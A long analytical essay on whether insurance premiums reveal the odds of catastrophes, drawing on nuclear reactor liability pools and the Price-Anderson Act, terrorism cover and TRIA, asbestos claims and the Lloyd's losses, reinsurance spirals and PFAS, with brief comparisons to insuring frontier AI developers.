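Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) estimated the odds differently in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. The NRC had commissioned them to study whether utilities could insure one another against the cost of dismantling a reactor. To do this, they compared three sources for the chance of an accident bad enough to close a reactor permanently and leave extra contamination.

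American light-water reactors, the standard commercial design, had one such accident, Three Mile Island, in 517 reactor-years. Excluding nine small early plants, the rate was one in 416. Including six plants of other designs added a second accident, at the Fermi 1 reactor, and raised the rate to one in 270. They doubted that this figure was very informative about the plants then in use.

When they turned to premiums, they rejected Denenberg's use of layers and used the whole premium. The law made owners buy all the liability cover on offer, so it was not clear that the split between layers meant anything to the insurer. In 1981 the average reactor paid $380,000 for $160 million of liability cover. They assumed that 70% of this premium was for claims, that nearly all the claims money would go on major accidents, and that such an accident would cost the insurers $73 million to $93 million on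 average. Dividing that cost by the claims portion of the premium gives one major accident every 280 to 350 reactor-years. They then adjusted for interest and refunds, and made similar calculations for insurance on the plants themselves. They concluded that commercial insurers were working from odds of about 1 in 400 per reactor-year, with extreme estimates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

The third source was the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000, give or take a factor of five. Even if every melt cost the insurers the full $160 million, those odds would justify a premium of only about $12,700. Chernick and colleagues decided not to use the study.

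The study's odds of 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000 describe different events. The 1 in 400, inferred from insurance premiums, is for an accident that costs insurers a great deal. The 1 in 20,000 is the government's figure for melted fuel, which it expected to do little damage outside the plant in most cases. Chernick and colleagues list this mismatch among the possible reasons for the gap, along with errors in the government's figure or in their own model of premiums. Trout presents both figures as odds of core damage and cites them as evidence that insurers were accurate in advance. But the premiums date from 1981, when insurers already knew about Three Mile Island. Only Denenberg had inferred odds from premiums before the accident.

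Most of the difference between the odds of 1 in 1,700 before the accident and 1 in 400 after it comes from the method of calculation, not from insurers' reaction to the accident. Applying Chernick and colleagues' calculation to the 1973 premium of $250,000, with major accidents costing between $25 million and the $95 million limit, gives odds of 1 in 300 to 1 in 350, the same as their unadjusted result for 1981. Insurers' apparent view of the risk had hardly changed, but two reasonable ways of reading the same 1973 price list give odds that differ by a factor of five. This is larger than the error Wood found in the insurers' forecast.

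The premiums of the utilities' own mutual insurers were even harder to interpret. One of these insurers covered damage to plants, returned unused money every year and could demand up to 14 extra annual premiums after an accident. Chernick and colleagues found its premiums consistent with a risk anywhere from 1 in 277 to 1 in 2,173. This supports the suspicion that a mutual's total premium mostly reflects how much cash its members want in reserve.

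### Caution, profit and refunds

Wood doubts Denenberg's assumption that the reactor insurers were indifferent to risk. Wood is also unsure whether they earned only normal profits, since members of a pool have every opportunity to fix prices. Chernick and colleagues think the charge for risk may have been small. In 1980 the worst single accident would have cost the pools $460 million. Foreign reinsurers would have paid half of that, and the other half was about 4% of a year's profits for a group of large American insurers. Most pool members barely mentioned Three Mile Island in their annual reports for 1979.

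The insurers' behavior suggests more caution than that. In *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*, McClure (1972) reports that the pools had made a substantial profit on insuring the plants against damage and still opposed any cut in rates. They pointed out that one accident could cost more than twice all the premiums they had earned in thirteen years. That is a sensible reason to keep the money, but it means the price stayed up whether or not the insurers' estimate of the risk had fallen.

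Refunds lower the implied odds further. The liability pools put the claims part of each premium into a fund, and after ten years they returned any unspent money to the plants' owners. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, report refunds in every year since 1967. In 1983 the insurers gave back 37% of the premiums from 1973, the year of Denenberg's testimony. If they had expected to refund that much, only 21% of the premium was for claims, rather than 58%, and the implied chance of an accident like Three Mile Island falls from 1 in 1,060 to about 1 in 2,900.

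That overstates the effect, because money returned ten years later is worth less. Discounting the refund at 7.6% a year, the average return on three-year Treasury securities over the 1970s, gives about 1 in 1,500. For the 1981 premiums, Chernick and colleagues calculate that refunds lowered the implied odds by between 4% and 34%, while the interest insurers could earn before paying claims raised them by about 31%, so the two adjustments roughly cancel.

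Refunds also give an insurer less reason to set the right price today, because it can refund any overcharge ten years later to customers who have to buy from it anyway. Butler counted the refunds in the plan's favor. Critics said the prices looked high, nobody had the facts to settle the matter, and the plan would correct the error automatically if the critics were right.

### The record since 1979

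Trout cites a 1992 NRC study of historical accident data, which he says shows that the insurers' pessimistic figures were more accurate than the government's. The later record fits the government's figures better. No American power reactor has had another accident like Three Mile Island, and the country has since added more than 4,000 reactor-years, with around 100 reactors in service for most of that time. Odds of 1 in 400 per reactor-year would imply about ten more such accidents over that period, and odds of 1 in 1,060 about four.

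There was one accident in roughly 4,500 reactor-years, so Wood's estimate of 1 in 1,060 was about four times too high, and the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 33,000 was about seven times too low. The best estimate may have been one that the regulator, the NRC, made after the accident. Dubin and Rothwell report that by the mid-1980s the NRC had raised its estimate of the probability of a core melt to 0.03% per reactor-year, or 1 in 3,300.

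This isn't quite a fair test of the 1973 premiums, because after Three Mile Island the NRC required new control-room displays, better emergency procedures and emergency response centers. But later premiums covered these improved reactors, and they look like worse estimates of the risk. Dubin and Rothwell put the average liability premium in 1987 at about $800,000, more than double the 1981 figure for the same $160 million of cover. Even assuming that administration took 60% of the money, they calculate that the premium implied a 0.9% chance of a serious release per reactor each year, thirty times the NRC's figure. With 100 reactors, that would mean almost one release a year. No American accident between 1981 and 1987 justified the increase, although the Chernobyl disaster happened in the Soviet Union in 1986. Dubin and Rothwell conclude that either the insurance was extremely expensive to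 run or insurers saw far more danger than the regulator did. Nearly forty years later, it is hard to believe that the danger was that high.

### Surcharges for individual reactors

Premiums could be too high across the whole industry and still rank the plants correctly by risk. By 1987, once a reactor had been running for two years, insurers were adjusting its liability premium with an "engineering rating factor". The factor was based on radiation exposure, significant events, the state of the containment and the plant's record with regulators. It could cut the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. Other differences in price came mainly from a reactor's size and the people and property around it, which affect the harm an accident would do more than its likelihood.

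Trout reports that the rating factor correlates with the NRC's findings about plants and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body. The correlation with NRC findings is partly due to insurers counting a plant's regulatory record when they set the factor. The correlation with the institute's index is better evidence that the insurers' inspectors could tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, because the institute usually keeps its index private. Neither correlation shows that plants with surcharges were more likely to have a serious accident, and there have been too few accidents to test this.

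The surcharges were also small compared with the differences in risk they were meant to reflect. Other things being equal, the worst-rated plant paid at most about 1.6 times as much as the best-rated one. Dubin and Rothwell cite engineering studies of particular plants that estimated the yearly chance of a core melt at 0.0002% to 0.1%, a 500-fold range.

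## Government backstops for reactor accidents and terrorism

In 1973, reactor insurers' premiums did not reflect any damage above $95 million, the most the insurers had promised to pay. A government backstop, whether a promise to pay or a cap on liability, likewise keeps the worst outcomes out of premiums.

Suppose two reactors each have a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of an accident that does more than $500 million of damage. One is in a desert, where the damage could not exceed $600 million. The other is near a large city, where it could reach $300 billion. If smaller accidents are equally likely at both, a $500 million policy has the same expected payout for either reactor, so an insurer that knew these risks would have no reason to charge the second owner more.

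### How the Price-Anderson Act divides a loss

In outline, the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, makes the owner of an American reactor responsible for all damage to the public. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most legal defenses. In return, the Act caps what owners can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts.

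Each site must carry as much private liability insurance as the market offers, which is now $500 million. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors split the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, the limit of the industry's liability. Congress would then decide whether to pay more, and the Act doesn't say where the money would come from.

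| Damage from one accident | Who pays | Charge in advance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers | About $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor |
| $500 million to $15.5 billion | Owners of all 95 reactors | None |
| $15.5 to $16.3 billion | The same owners, through the surcharge | None |
| Above $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | None |

Owners would pay in installments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year (Code of Federal Regulations, *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, 2026), so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

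The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium in 2025 as $1.1 million, which is 0.22% of the $500 million limit. If expenses take 30% of the premium, insurers lose money on average once the chance of a full payout exceeds about 1 in 650 a year. That ceiling on the probability applies only to the first $500 million, about 3% of what the industry could owe. There is no other premium to use, because every other American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents.

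Reactor owners have far more at stake than the insurers do, but they don't have to estimate the risk beforehand. Suppose the chance of an accident big enough to use up their shared layer is 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year. With 95 reactors, each owner's expected cost would be about $150,000 a year per reactor. If the chance were ten times higher, the expected cost would be $1.5 million, but owners would still pay nothing toward that layer until the accident happened. At a 2002 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization* (2003), Senator Harry Reid compared this to promising to pay for health insurance only after a diagnosis.

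Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *Environment and Energy*, object that premiums under the Act don't reflect how safely a plant is run. This is true of the much larger shared layer, where all plants owe the same amount regardless of safety, but not of the private layer, which has surcharges and discounts.

No American accident has yet cost more than the private layer covers. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, an amount in the top layer of the 1973 price list. But a larger accident could easily exceed the cap. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. A 1982 government study estimated 64,000 possible deaths from an accident at Indian Point, a plant 24 miles north of New York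 City. Heal and Kunreuther value those deaths at $6 million each, which comes to $384 billion before counting any other damage.

Private insurance covers even less for small reactors. An owner of reactors below 100 megawatts buys at most $74 million of cover and does not join the shared layer. The government pays claims above the private cover, up to a total of $560 million. The required amount of private cover depends on the reactor's power and the number of people living nearby, not on its design. One policy would cover a plant with six of the 77-megawatt reactors designed by the company NuScale. Private insurers would therefore price at most about an eighth of the capped liability for a type of plant with hardly any operating record.

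### Estimating the missing price

The cap is a subsidy because owners would pay more if they had to insure against damage above it. Economists have tried to estimate the size of the subsidy by extrapolating from the price of the lower layers of coverage.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, assumed that the chance of an accident falls with its size along a particular curve, the log-logistic. If S(x) is the yearly chance of damage above x million dollars, the curve is

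S(x) = 1 / (1 + Ax^b)

They fixed the curve's two unknowns, A and b, using the premium for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. The area under the curve above the cap is then the expected damage that owners don't have to insure. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor a year under the old cap of $560 million, and $21 million after Congress raised the cap to $7 billion in 1988.

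Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance policy. The policy pays the first $160 million of the cost of any accident, however large, but they had treated it as paying only for accidents that cost less than $160 million in total. Their calculation therefore attributed the whole premium to small accidents, which made accidents look more likely than they were. Correcting this reduced the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million under the old cap and $2.3 million under the new one.

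In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy even lower, at about $600,000 per reactor a year, or less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. By then the liability cap had risen above $10 billion, which by itself would make the subsidy smaller.

The subsidy estimates depend surprisingly little on insurers' prices. *Capping Environmental Liability*, by Heyes and Liston-Heyes, applied the same method to a Canadian reactor whose owner paid a premium of C$125,000. Because experts disagreed about the worst accident, the paper used damages from $1 billion to $100 billion, with odds of either one in a million or one in 100,000. The implied subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year. The premium was the same throughout, so this 300-fold range comes entirely from the experts' assumptions about the accident.

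The arithmetic is doubtful too. The corrected American calculation uses an expected payout of $280,000 a year on the first $160 million, and an 8-in-10-million chance each year of damage above $10 billion. Solving the two resulting equations exactly gives a b of about 1.24 and an expected loss above the $7 billion cap of $36,000 a year. If expenses take up 30% of the price, the subsidy would be about $52,000, not $2.3 million. For $2.3 million to be right, an accident above $10 billion would have to cost around $2 trillion on average.

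The likely cause is the method of fitting the curve. The economists divided the left side of each equation by its right side and looked for a curve that made the product of the two ratios about one. They believed this would bring both ratios close to one, so that both equations would nearly hold, but the product is also one when the first ratio is ten and the second is one tenth. That might explain an odd result in the Canadian paper, where making a $10 billion accident ten times as likely raised the subsidy by only 11%.

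Anthony Heyes later disowned the approach. In Regulation (2002), he called both American estimates, including his own, unreliable at best. The method assumes that insurers know the true odds and set premiums accordingly, so that economists can recover the odds from the premiums. Heyes thinks insurers don't know the odds either, and that they and economists share a "symmetric ignorance". His own guess was 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a large reactor, even the bottom of that range is around $40 million a year, well above either estimate for the 1988 cap.

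### Terrorism before and after 2001

According to Heal and Kunreuther, American insurers covered terrorism before September 11, 2001 under standard commercial policies that neither mentioned nor priced it, and only some marine, aviation and political risk policies excluded it. The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center cost insurers $725 million. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, though the largest property losses fell on the federal government, which covered them itself. Neither attack made insurers reconsider, because they thought a major loss too unlikely to deserve attention.

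Anyone who had used commercial premiums in 2000 to estimate the risk of terrorism would have found none. Premiums alone don't show whether insurers have studied a danger and judged it negligible or never thought about it. Insurers failed to charge for terrorism even though they had no backstop and their own money was fully exposed.

The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion for damage and interrupted business. Insurers began excluding terrorism from commercial policies. According to Insurance Journal (2026), this put construction projects on hold because lenders required terrorism cover.

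Before the September 11 attacks, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterward, insurers offered it only $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million a year. The annual premium had risen from about 0.017% of the limit to 4.6%, a 276-fold increase. That is not far below the 6% to 10% that insurers have mentioned for AI catastrophes.

If expenses take 30% of the premium, the old price implies at most a 1 in 8,600 chance of a full payout each year, and the new price implies at most a 1 in 31 chance. Insurers can hardly have believed the second figure, because if a hundred American airports and landmarks had each faced those odds, there would have been about three enormous attacks a year.

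Much of the new price was probably a charge for uncertainty about the risk. Heal and Kunreuther describe a survey in which 463 actuaries priced cover for a defective product. The chance of a loss was 1 in 1,000 in both versions, but in one that figure was only a best guess. The median premium in that version was five times higher when losses were independent, and ten times higher when they would all happen together. Dividing O'Hare's price by ten to remove such a markup would lower the implied chance of a loss to about 1 in 310. Insurers had also just lost a great deal of capital, which raises prices even if their estimates of the risk don't change.

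### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). Commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, which customers may decline, and the Treasury pays part of the losses (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026).

The Treasury pays only if its Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses for the year pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before in the lines of business the program covers. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80% of the losses and the insurer pays 20%. Once total insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, the Treasury stops paying, and so do insurers that have met their deductibles. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection.

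In this example, an attack causes $50 billion of insured losses, split equally among ten insurers that each earned $5 billion in premiums in the covered lines. Each insurer pays a $1 billion deductible, for a total of $10 billion. Of the remaining $40 billion, the insurers pay $8 billion and the Treasury pays $32 billion. The insurers therefore pay $18 billion in all, or 36% of the loss. The table applies the same rules to the same insurers for attacks of other sizes.

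| Insured loss | Insurers pay | Treasury pays | Nobody has promised to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $50 billion | $18 billion | $32 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $28 billion | $72 billion | $0 |
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $72 billion | $200 billion |

If the $50 billion attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $500 million, but premiums need to cover only $180 million of it. Someone who overlooked the federal share would infer a chance of 0.36% from the premiums. That error is easy to correct because the rules are public. Errors about the largest attacks are harder to correct, because a $300 billion attack costs insurers the same as a $100 billion attack. If insurers came to think the larger attack was much more likely and the smaller one less likely by the same amount, their premiums wouldn't change.

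The split also depends on how the loss is spread among insurers. If the $50 billion were spread across every commercial insurer, their deductibles could absorb most or all of it. An insurer pricing this risk has to guess how concentrated the losses from an attack would be, and whether the Treasury Secretary would certify the attack. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, asks whether a program designed for physical attacks could work as a backstop for catastrophic cyberterrorism. As long as insurers don't know how much the government would pay, their premiums will partly reflect a guess about it.

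The Treasury can recover its money later. When insurers' payments fall short of an industry-wide amount, which the Treasury recalculates every year, it must collect 140% of the part of the shortfall that it covered. For the attack in the example, it would have to collect $44.8 billion if the industry-wide amount is $50 billion or more. The money would come from a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of customers who had declined terrorism cover. Policyholders as a group may therefore pay more than the government spent, but the surcharge is not based on the risk of an attack and is zero before one happens.

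TRIA expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034. Its bill would also raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on September 28, but the two bills differ, so Congress still had to agree on one text (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). No certified attack has ever triggered the program (Hemenway, 2026), so neither the insurers' prices nor the Treasury's promise has faced a real test.

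### No cover, or a government fee

Supporters of backstops would reply that without them there may be no price at all. TRIA lapsed briefly in December 2014. Insurers had already filed terrorism exclusions with state regulators in case this happened, and *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from the Office of Senator Crapo, reports that these took effect automatically and made cover effectively unavailable nationwide. Reid made a similar point about reactors in 2002, saying that after almost fifty years private insurers would still cover a plant for only a few hundred million dollars.

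This is a strong argument for backstops, since limited cover is worth more to victims than none. A backstop also helps anyone who wants a second estimate of the risk, up to a point, because it removes the losses that could bankrupt an insurer. Insurers can then quote for the smaller losses, and with less loading. O'Hare's price in the months without a backstop was a market price backed by a great deal of private money, but it was nearly useless as a forecast.

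A government could instead charge a fee for its protection that rises with the risk. Under the original Price-Anderson Act, the government promised $500 million above the private cover, and reactor owners paid it $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of thermal power. For a large reactor, the fee was about $90,000 a year, or $180 per million dollars of protection, far below the private pools' minimum of $1,000. The fee depended only on a reactor's power, so a badly run plant paid the same as a well-run one of equal size.

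Other federal programs have come closer to charging for risk. Since 1990 the National Flood Insurance Program has linked its prices to the precautions communities take. After 2001 airlines paid premiums into a federal fund for liability from terrorism, although its limit was only $100 million.

To set a fee for a backstop, someone in government would have to estimate the risk of the worst outcomes, and that person might have intelligence or inspection reports that no insurer can see. But officials don't lose their own money if the estimate is too low, and the industry paying the fee will lobby to keep it low. The fee would reflect an official estimate of the risk, like the one in the Reactor Safety Study. A fee on frontier developers would have the same weakness.

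Heal and Kunreuther would prefer private insurers to carry more of the risk. The private insurance layer for reactors was $300 million when they wrote, while insurers elsewhere were covering catastrophes of $10 billion or more. It has since grown to $500 million. Each increase puts a market price on a little more of the risk, but even a $10 billion layer would leave out most of the cost of an accident like Fukushima.

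## Asbestos claims and the losses at Lloyd's

Premiums can be misleading even without a backstop. From the 1940s to the 1970s, insurers covered American asbestos manufacturers with their own money and charged almost nothing for what became one of the largest liabilities in their history. Ordinary policies covered the asbestos risk, as they did terrorism before 2001, and they may now cover some AI losses.

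Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral fiber that builders and shipyards once used heavily as insulation. People who inhale it can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or cancers such as mesothelioma, usually 20 to 40 years later. Lawyers call the resulting claims long-tail. *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* (Abraham, 2020) defines these as claims for hidden injury or damage that appears only many years after the conduct that caused it.

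### One illness, many policies

Most manufacturers held occurrence policies, which pay for injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues decades later. The year of injury is harder to identify for an asbestos disease than for an accident, because the disease may begin under one policy, develop under ten more and become noticeable under another.

In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide which of these policies should pay. Keene had made insulation containing asbestos from 1948 to 1972, faced more than 6,000 lawsuits, and had bought cover from four insurers since 1961. Three argued that injury happens only when the disease appears. The fourth, Hartford, argued that it happens when a worker inhales the fibers, and that each insurer should pay only for its share of the years of exposure.

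The court decided that inhaling the fibers, the hidden progress of the disease and its appearance all counted as injury. Any policy in force at any of these stages had to cover Keene's whole liability to a victim, up to the policy limit. Keene could choose which policy paid, and the insurers would then divide the bill among themselves.

Keene couldn't add together the limits of several policies for one victim, but it could assign different victims to different years' policies. Suppose a manufacturer bought $10 million of cover a year for 15 years, and its victims inhaled asbestos before the first policy began and fell ill after the last one ended. The manufacturer could use up one policy after another and collect $150 million. An insurer that had sold all 15 policies would owe 15 times as much as it would if all the injuries had happened in one year.

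Other courts disagreed, and by the end of 1981 one had counted only exposure and another only the appearance of disease. The disagreement mattered a great deal at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market that had covered many asbestos companies and reinsured their American insurers. The England and Wales Court of Appeal's judgment in *Jaffray & Ors v Society of Lloyd's* (2002) describes a briefing for auditors there in January 1982. The briefing put the claims received at about $2 billion, and London's share at 40% if exposure counted and 10% if only the appearance of disease did. London therefore owed about $810 million or $200 million, depending on how American judges read policies sold decades earlier.

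### What insurers knew and what they charged

American and Canadian life insurers had recognized the danger of asbestos by 1918, when Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, wrote in a US government bulletin that they generally turned asbestos workers away. In 1930 two British factory inspectors reported asbestosis in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they had examined. The epidemiologist Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, and in 1964 Irving Selikoff published evidence of high cancer death rates among American insulation workers.

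Liability insurers kept selling manufacturers general cover without a meaningful charge for the risk of asbestos disease. Around 1960 they widened their standard policies, which had covered one-off accidents, to include harm that builds up over time.

Underwriters weren't necessarily ignoring the doctors, because in 1960 a sick worker could usually expect workers' compensation from an employer but little from the manufacturer. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that every manufacturer that had contributed to a worker's disease was liable for all the damages. An underwriter in 1960 would have had to predict this change in the law as well as the illnesses to price asbestos properly.

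Abraham argues that almost nobody in law saw mass lawsuits of this kind coming, and that there was little to warn them. John Goldberg, who reviewed his work for Jotwell in 2026, is less sure. He points out that before 1966 legal scholars were already discussing whether class actions could handle "mass torts", but he doubts that anyone in 1960 could have imagined such litigation in its present form.

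According to the D.C. Circuit, it was widely known by about 1976 that prolonged inhalation of asbestos was likely to cause disease, and insurers stopped selling adequate cover for it. Until then they had charged almost nothing for this cover, so someone watching premiums would probably never have seen a reasonable estimate of the risk.

### Estimates made after the warning

Insurers still had to pay claims on the old policies, so they had to keep estimating the total. At the January 1982 briefing, Lloyd's had been notified of about 15,000 claims and was receiving 400 more a month. The speaker expected about 25,000 by the mid-to-late 1980s. By March he thought 50,000 new claims over ten years was realistic. He also thought reports of up to 2 million could well be exaggerated. A senior auditor noted that the maximum was 11 million, roughly the highest estimate of the number of American workers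 exposed to asbestos.

Later that year Conning & Company, an American firm of investment analysts, forecast that asbestos would cost the entire insurance industry $4 billion to $10 billion, and it thought the lower end was most likely. It expected claims to peak in the 1980s and almost disappear by 2010.

The rating agency AM Best raised its own estimate of American insurers' asbestos losses from $75 billion to $85 billion in 2012 (Claims Journal, 2012) and to $100 billion in 2016 (Insurance Journal, 2016). AM Best's *Best's Special Report* of December 2025 keeps the estimate at $100 billion. This figure is net of reinsurance, so it excludes whatever American insurers recovered from reinsurers abroad. Insurers' new asbestos losses rose 37% in 2024, to $1.5 billion, although Conning had expected claims to be minimal by then.

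The $100 billion is at least ten times Conning's forecast. Inflation explains only part of the difference, since consumer prices little more than tripled between 1982 and 2024. Even if insurers had paid the whole amount in 2024 dollars, it would be worth about $31 billion in 1982 prices, or three to eight times the forecast.

Trout thinks insurers price dangers fairly well once they know about them. Asbestos is a counterexample, because the whole industry was discussing it in 1982 and respected forecasts of the claims were still far too low. Incentives can't be the only reason the forecasts were low, since Conning, which made one of them, would not have to pay the claims.

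### How Lloyd's passed old claims to new members

Incentives help explain what happened at Lloyd's. Its money came from individual members, called Names, who joined groups called syndicates. Names had unlimited personal liability for their share of a syndicate's losses, so they had more at stake than the shareholders of an ordinary insurer, but professional underwriters set the prices on their behalf.

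Each syndicate closed its accounts for a given year after three years. It did this by paying the members of a later year a premium, called reinsurance to close, to take over all the remaining claims. Those members usually belonged to the same syndicate, so the two sides were not independent companies bargaining over the price.

The people who set this premium repriced old asbestos claims every year, and they had increasingly good reason to worry about them. The England and Wales Court of Appeal concluded that the premium had been too low, and that new members had therefore inherited enormous losses. A low premium protected the profits of the closing year at the expense of later members. Trout describes a similar temptation for underwriters of long-tail risks, who can win business now by charging too little and leave the consequences to their successors.

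In February 1982 a letter on behalf of six audit firms that together did most of the syndicates' audits warned Lloyd's managers of "the impossibility of determining the liability" for asbestos. Lloyd's told syndicates to make substantial allowance for claims not yet reported, but set no minimum. Its governing committee softened a draft letter requiring agents to tell Names about asbestos, and the final version only "strongly advised" them to. Another committee decided not to mention asbestos specifically in the briefing for interviews with prospective members.

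Names later sued Lloyd's for fraud and lost. According to Maitland Chambers' *Society of Lloyd's v Sir William Otho Jaffray & Ors* (2002), the Names failed to prove that the relevant people at Lloyd's disbelieved their own statements or were reckless about whether those statements were true. The trial judge also rejected the allegation that Lloyd's had recruited new members to dilute its old losses, Insurance Times reported. Lloyd's lawyers argued that many syndicates had disclosed their asbestos problem in their annual reports (Insurance Journal). Even without fraud, a price can be too low when the people setting it are uncertain and somebody else will pay for most of the error.

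Some syndicates also took over other syndicates' liabilities from old underwriting years. In March 1982 a Lloyd's committee worried that these deals might concentrate asbestos liabilities in comparatively few syndicates. Aon's *Lloyd's Legacy Report* (2026) names Outhwaite and Merrett as early buyers of such business, and says that a surge of asbestos, pollution and health claims hit them heavily in the later 1980s. The buyers charged too little to take on these liabilities, and their deals are a better test of pricing than the policies of the 1950s because professionals could negotiate them knowing that asbestos was a problem.

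### Reinsurance that came back

Many Lloyd's syndicates bought reinsurance from one another, so a claim could leave a syndicate and later come back to it. Reinsurance could therefore spread losses less widely than Names might reasonably have believed. The auditor who wrote the February 1982 letter expected asbestos losses to "fly round the market with some speed". The best account of how claims circulated concerns sudden catastrophes, such as the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

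Bain (1999), in *Insurance Spirals and the London Market*, uses the example of an oil rig insured for $1.2 billion. Two hundred insurers inside the market each cover $6 million of it. Each keeps the first $1 million of its loss and buys reinsurance for the rest. A hundred outside reinsurers share the lowest layers of this reinsurance with the insiders, but the insiders sell all the higher layers to one another. Of the insiders, 150 also buy extra protection against the claims that come back to them, and the other 50 don't.

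| Loss on the rig | Each of the 50 insiders without extra protection pays | Each of the 150 insiders with it pays | Each outsider pays | Total claims, counting each time a claim is passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | $200 million |
| $300 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $600 million |
| $550 million | $6 million | $1 million | $1 million | $2.3 billion |
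| $1.2 billion | $9.25 million | $4.25 million | $1 million | $2.95 billion |

As the loss rises from $300 million to $550 million, 50 insurers, a quarter of the insiders, bear the entire increase. They had no larger share of the rig than the others, but their reinsurance ran out first.

The circulating claims also made the price of each layer misleading. The top half-million dollars of the $5 million of reinsurance that every insider bought would have paid only if the loss on the rig exceeded $1.1 billion, but because claims circulated, any loss much above $300 million would use up that layer. Bain reports that underwriters kept charging much less for high layers than for low ones, as if claims on them were still unlikely. Anyone who estimated the odds from these prices would have thought the high layers far safer than they were. Underwriters who understood the problem could sell low layers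 at a good price, buy high ones cheaply, and keep the difference at little risk.

Lloyd's bore 36% of the losses from Hurricane Hugo in 1989, although a study a few years earlier had estimated its likely share of losses from a major American storm at about 15%. Claims from Piper Alpha reportedly totaled ten times the insured loss.

Lloyd's lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992. Bell (2014), in *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral*, calls the collapse of excess of loss reinsurance arrangements a key factor in the crisis. But Aon thinks asbestos, pollution and health claims put the most pressure on the market. The number of active Names fell from 34,000 in 1988 to just over 12,000 by the 1996 rescue, according to Eisenhammer's *Equitas day*.

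The rescue moved nearly all liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new company, Equitas. According to *LLM1020*, a page in the internal manual of HMRC, the British tax authority, the aim was to attract new members by sparing them the old losses. In 2006 a company in Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway group agreed to reinsure Equitas and provide up to $7 billion of further cover.

### Policies that pay by the date of the claim

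Insurers can avoid much of this problem with claims-made policies, which pay only for claims that victims make during the policy year or a set reporting period afterward. These policies later became common for professional mistakes and pollution, but most ordinary American liability policies still cover injuries that happen during the policy year, no matter when the victim makes a claim.

Premiums for the two kinds of policy reflect different risks. Suppose a product sold this year has a 1% chance of causing injuries this year that lead to $1 billion of claims 30 years from now. The expected loss is $10 million. An insurer selling an occurrence policy could invest the premium at 5%, so it would need only $2.3 million today. Someone who ignored the interest would infer odds of about 1 in 430 instead of 1 in 100, but the premium would at least reflect the risk.

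A claims-made premium for this year would include nothing for those injuries, however well the insurer understood the danger. The price would start to reflect them only as the lawsuits approached, and by then the insurer could refuse to renew. In *Keene*, three insurers argued for a reading of their old policies that would have had a similar effect. The D.C. Circuit rejected that reading because it would have let insurers stop selling cover once they saw the diseases coming, and leave Keene to pay for most of them.

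Claims-made premiums are probably more accurate for the claims they cover, because insurers find out sooner whether they were wrong. But the premium for a frontier developer's one-year claims-made policy would reflect little of the risk that this year's models cause harm nobody notices until later. Abraham suggests selling liability policies that last several years, which would make insurers look further ahead, but even five years is short compared with the delay in asbestos claims.

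### PFAS

Insurers now have better tools for spotting such dangers. Carrier Management (2017) describes Praedicat, a company that models when a scientific theory about harm is likely to lead to lawsuits and how the resulting claims would affect occurrence policies.

PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in nonstick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam, are a recent test. Manufacturers have made them since the 1940s. By 2012 a panel of epidemiologists, set up under a legal settlement with DuPont, had found probable links between one of them and six diseases. In 2023 the manufacturer 3M agreed to pay more than $10 billion to American water suppliers. Some people who are not ill have also sued because they have PFAS in their blood. If courts accepted that as an injury, insurers might have to pay under many more years of old policies.

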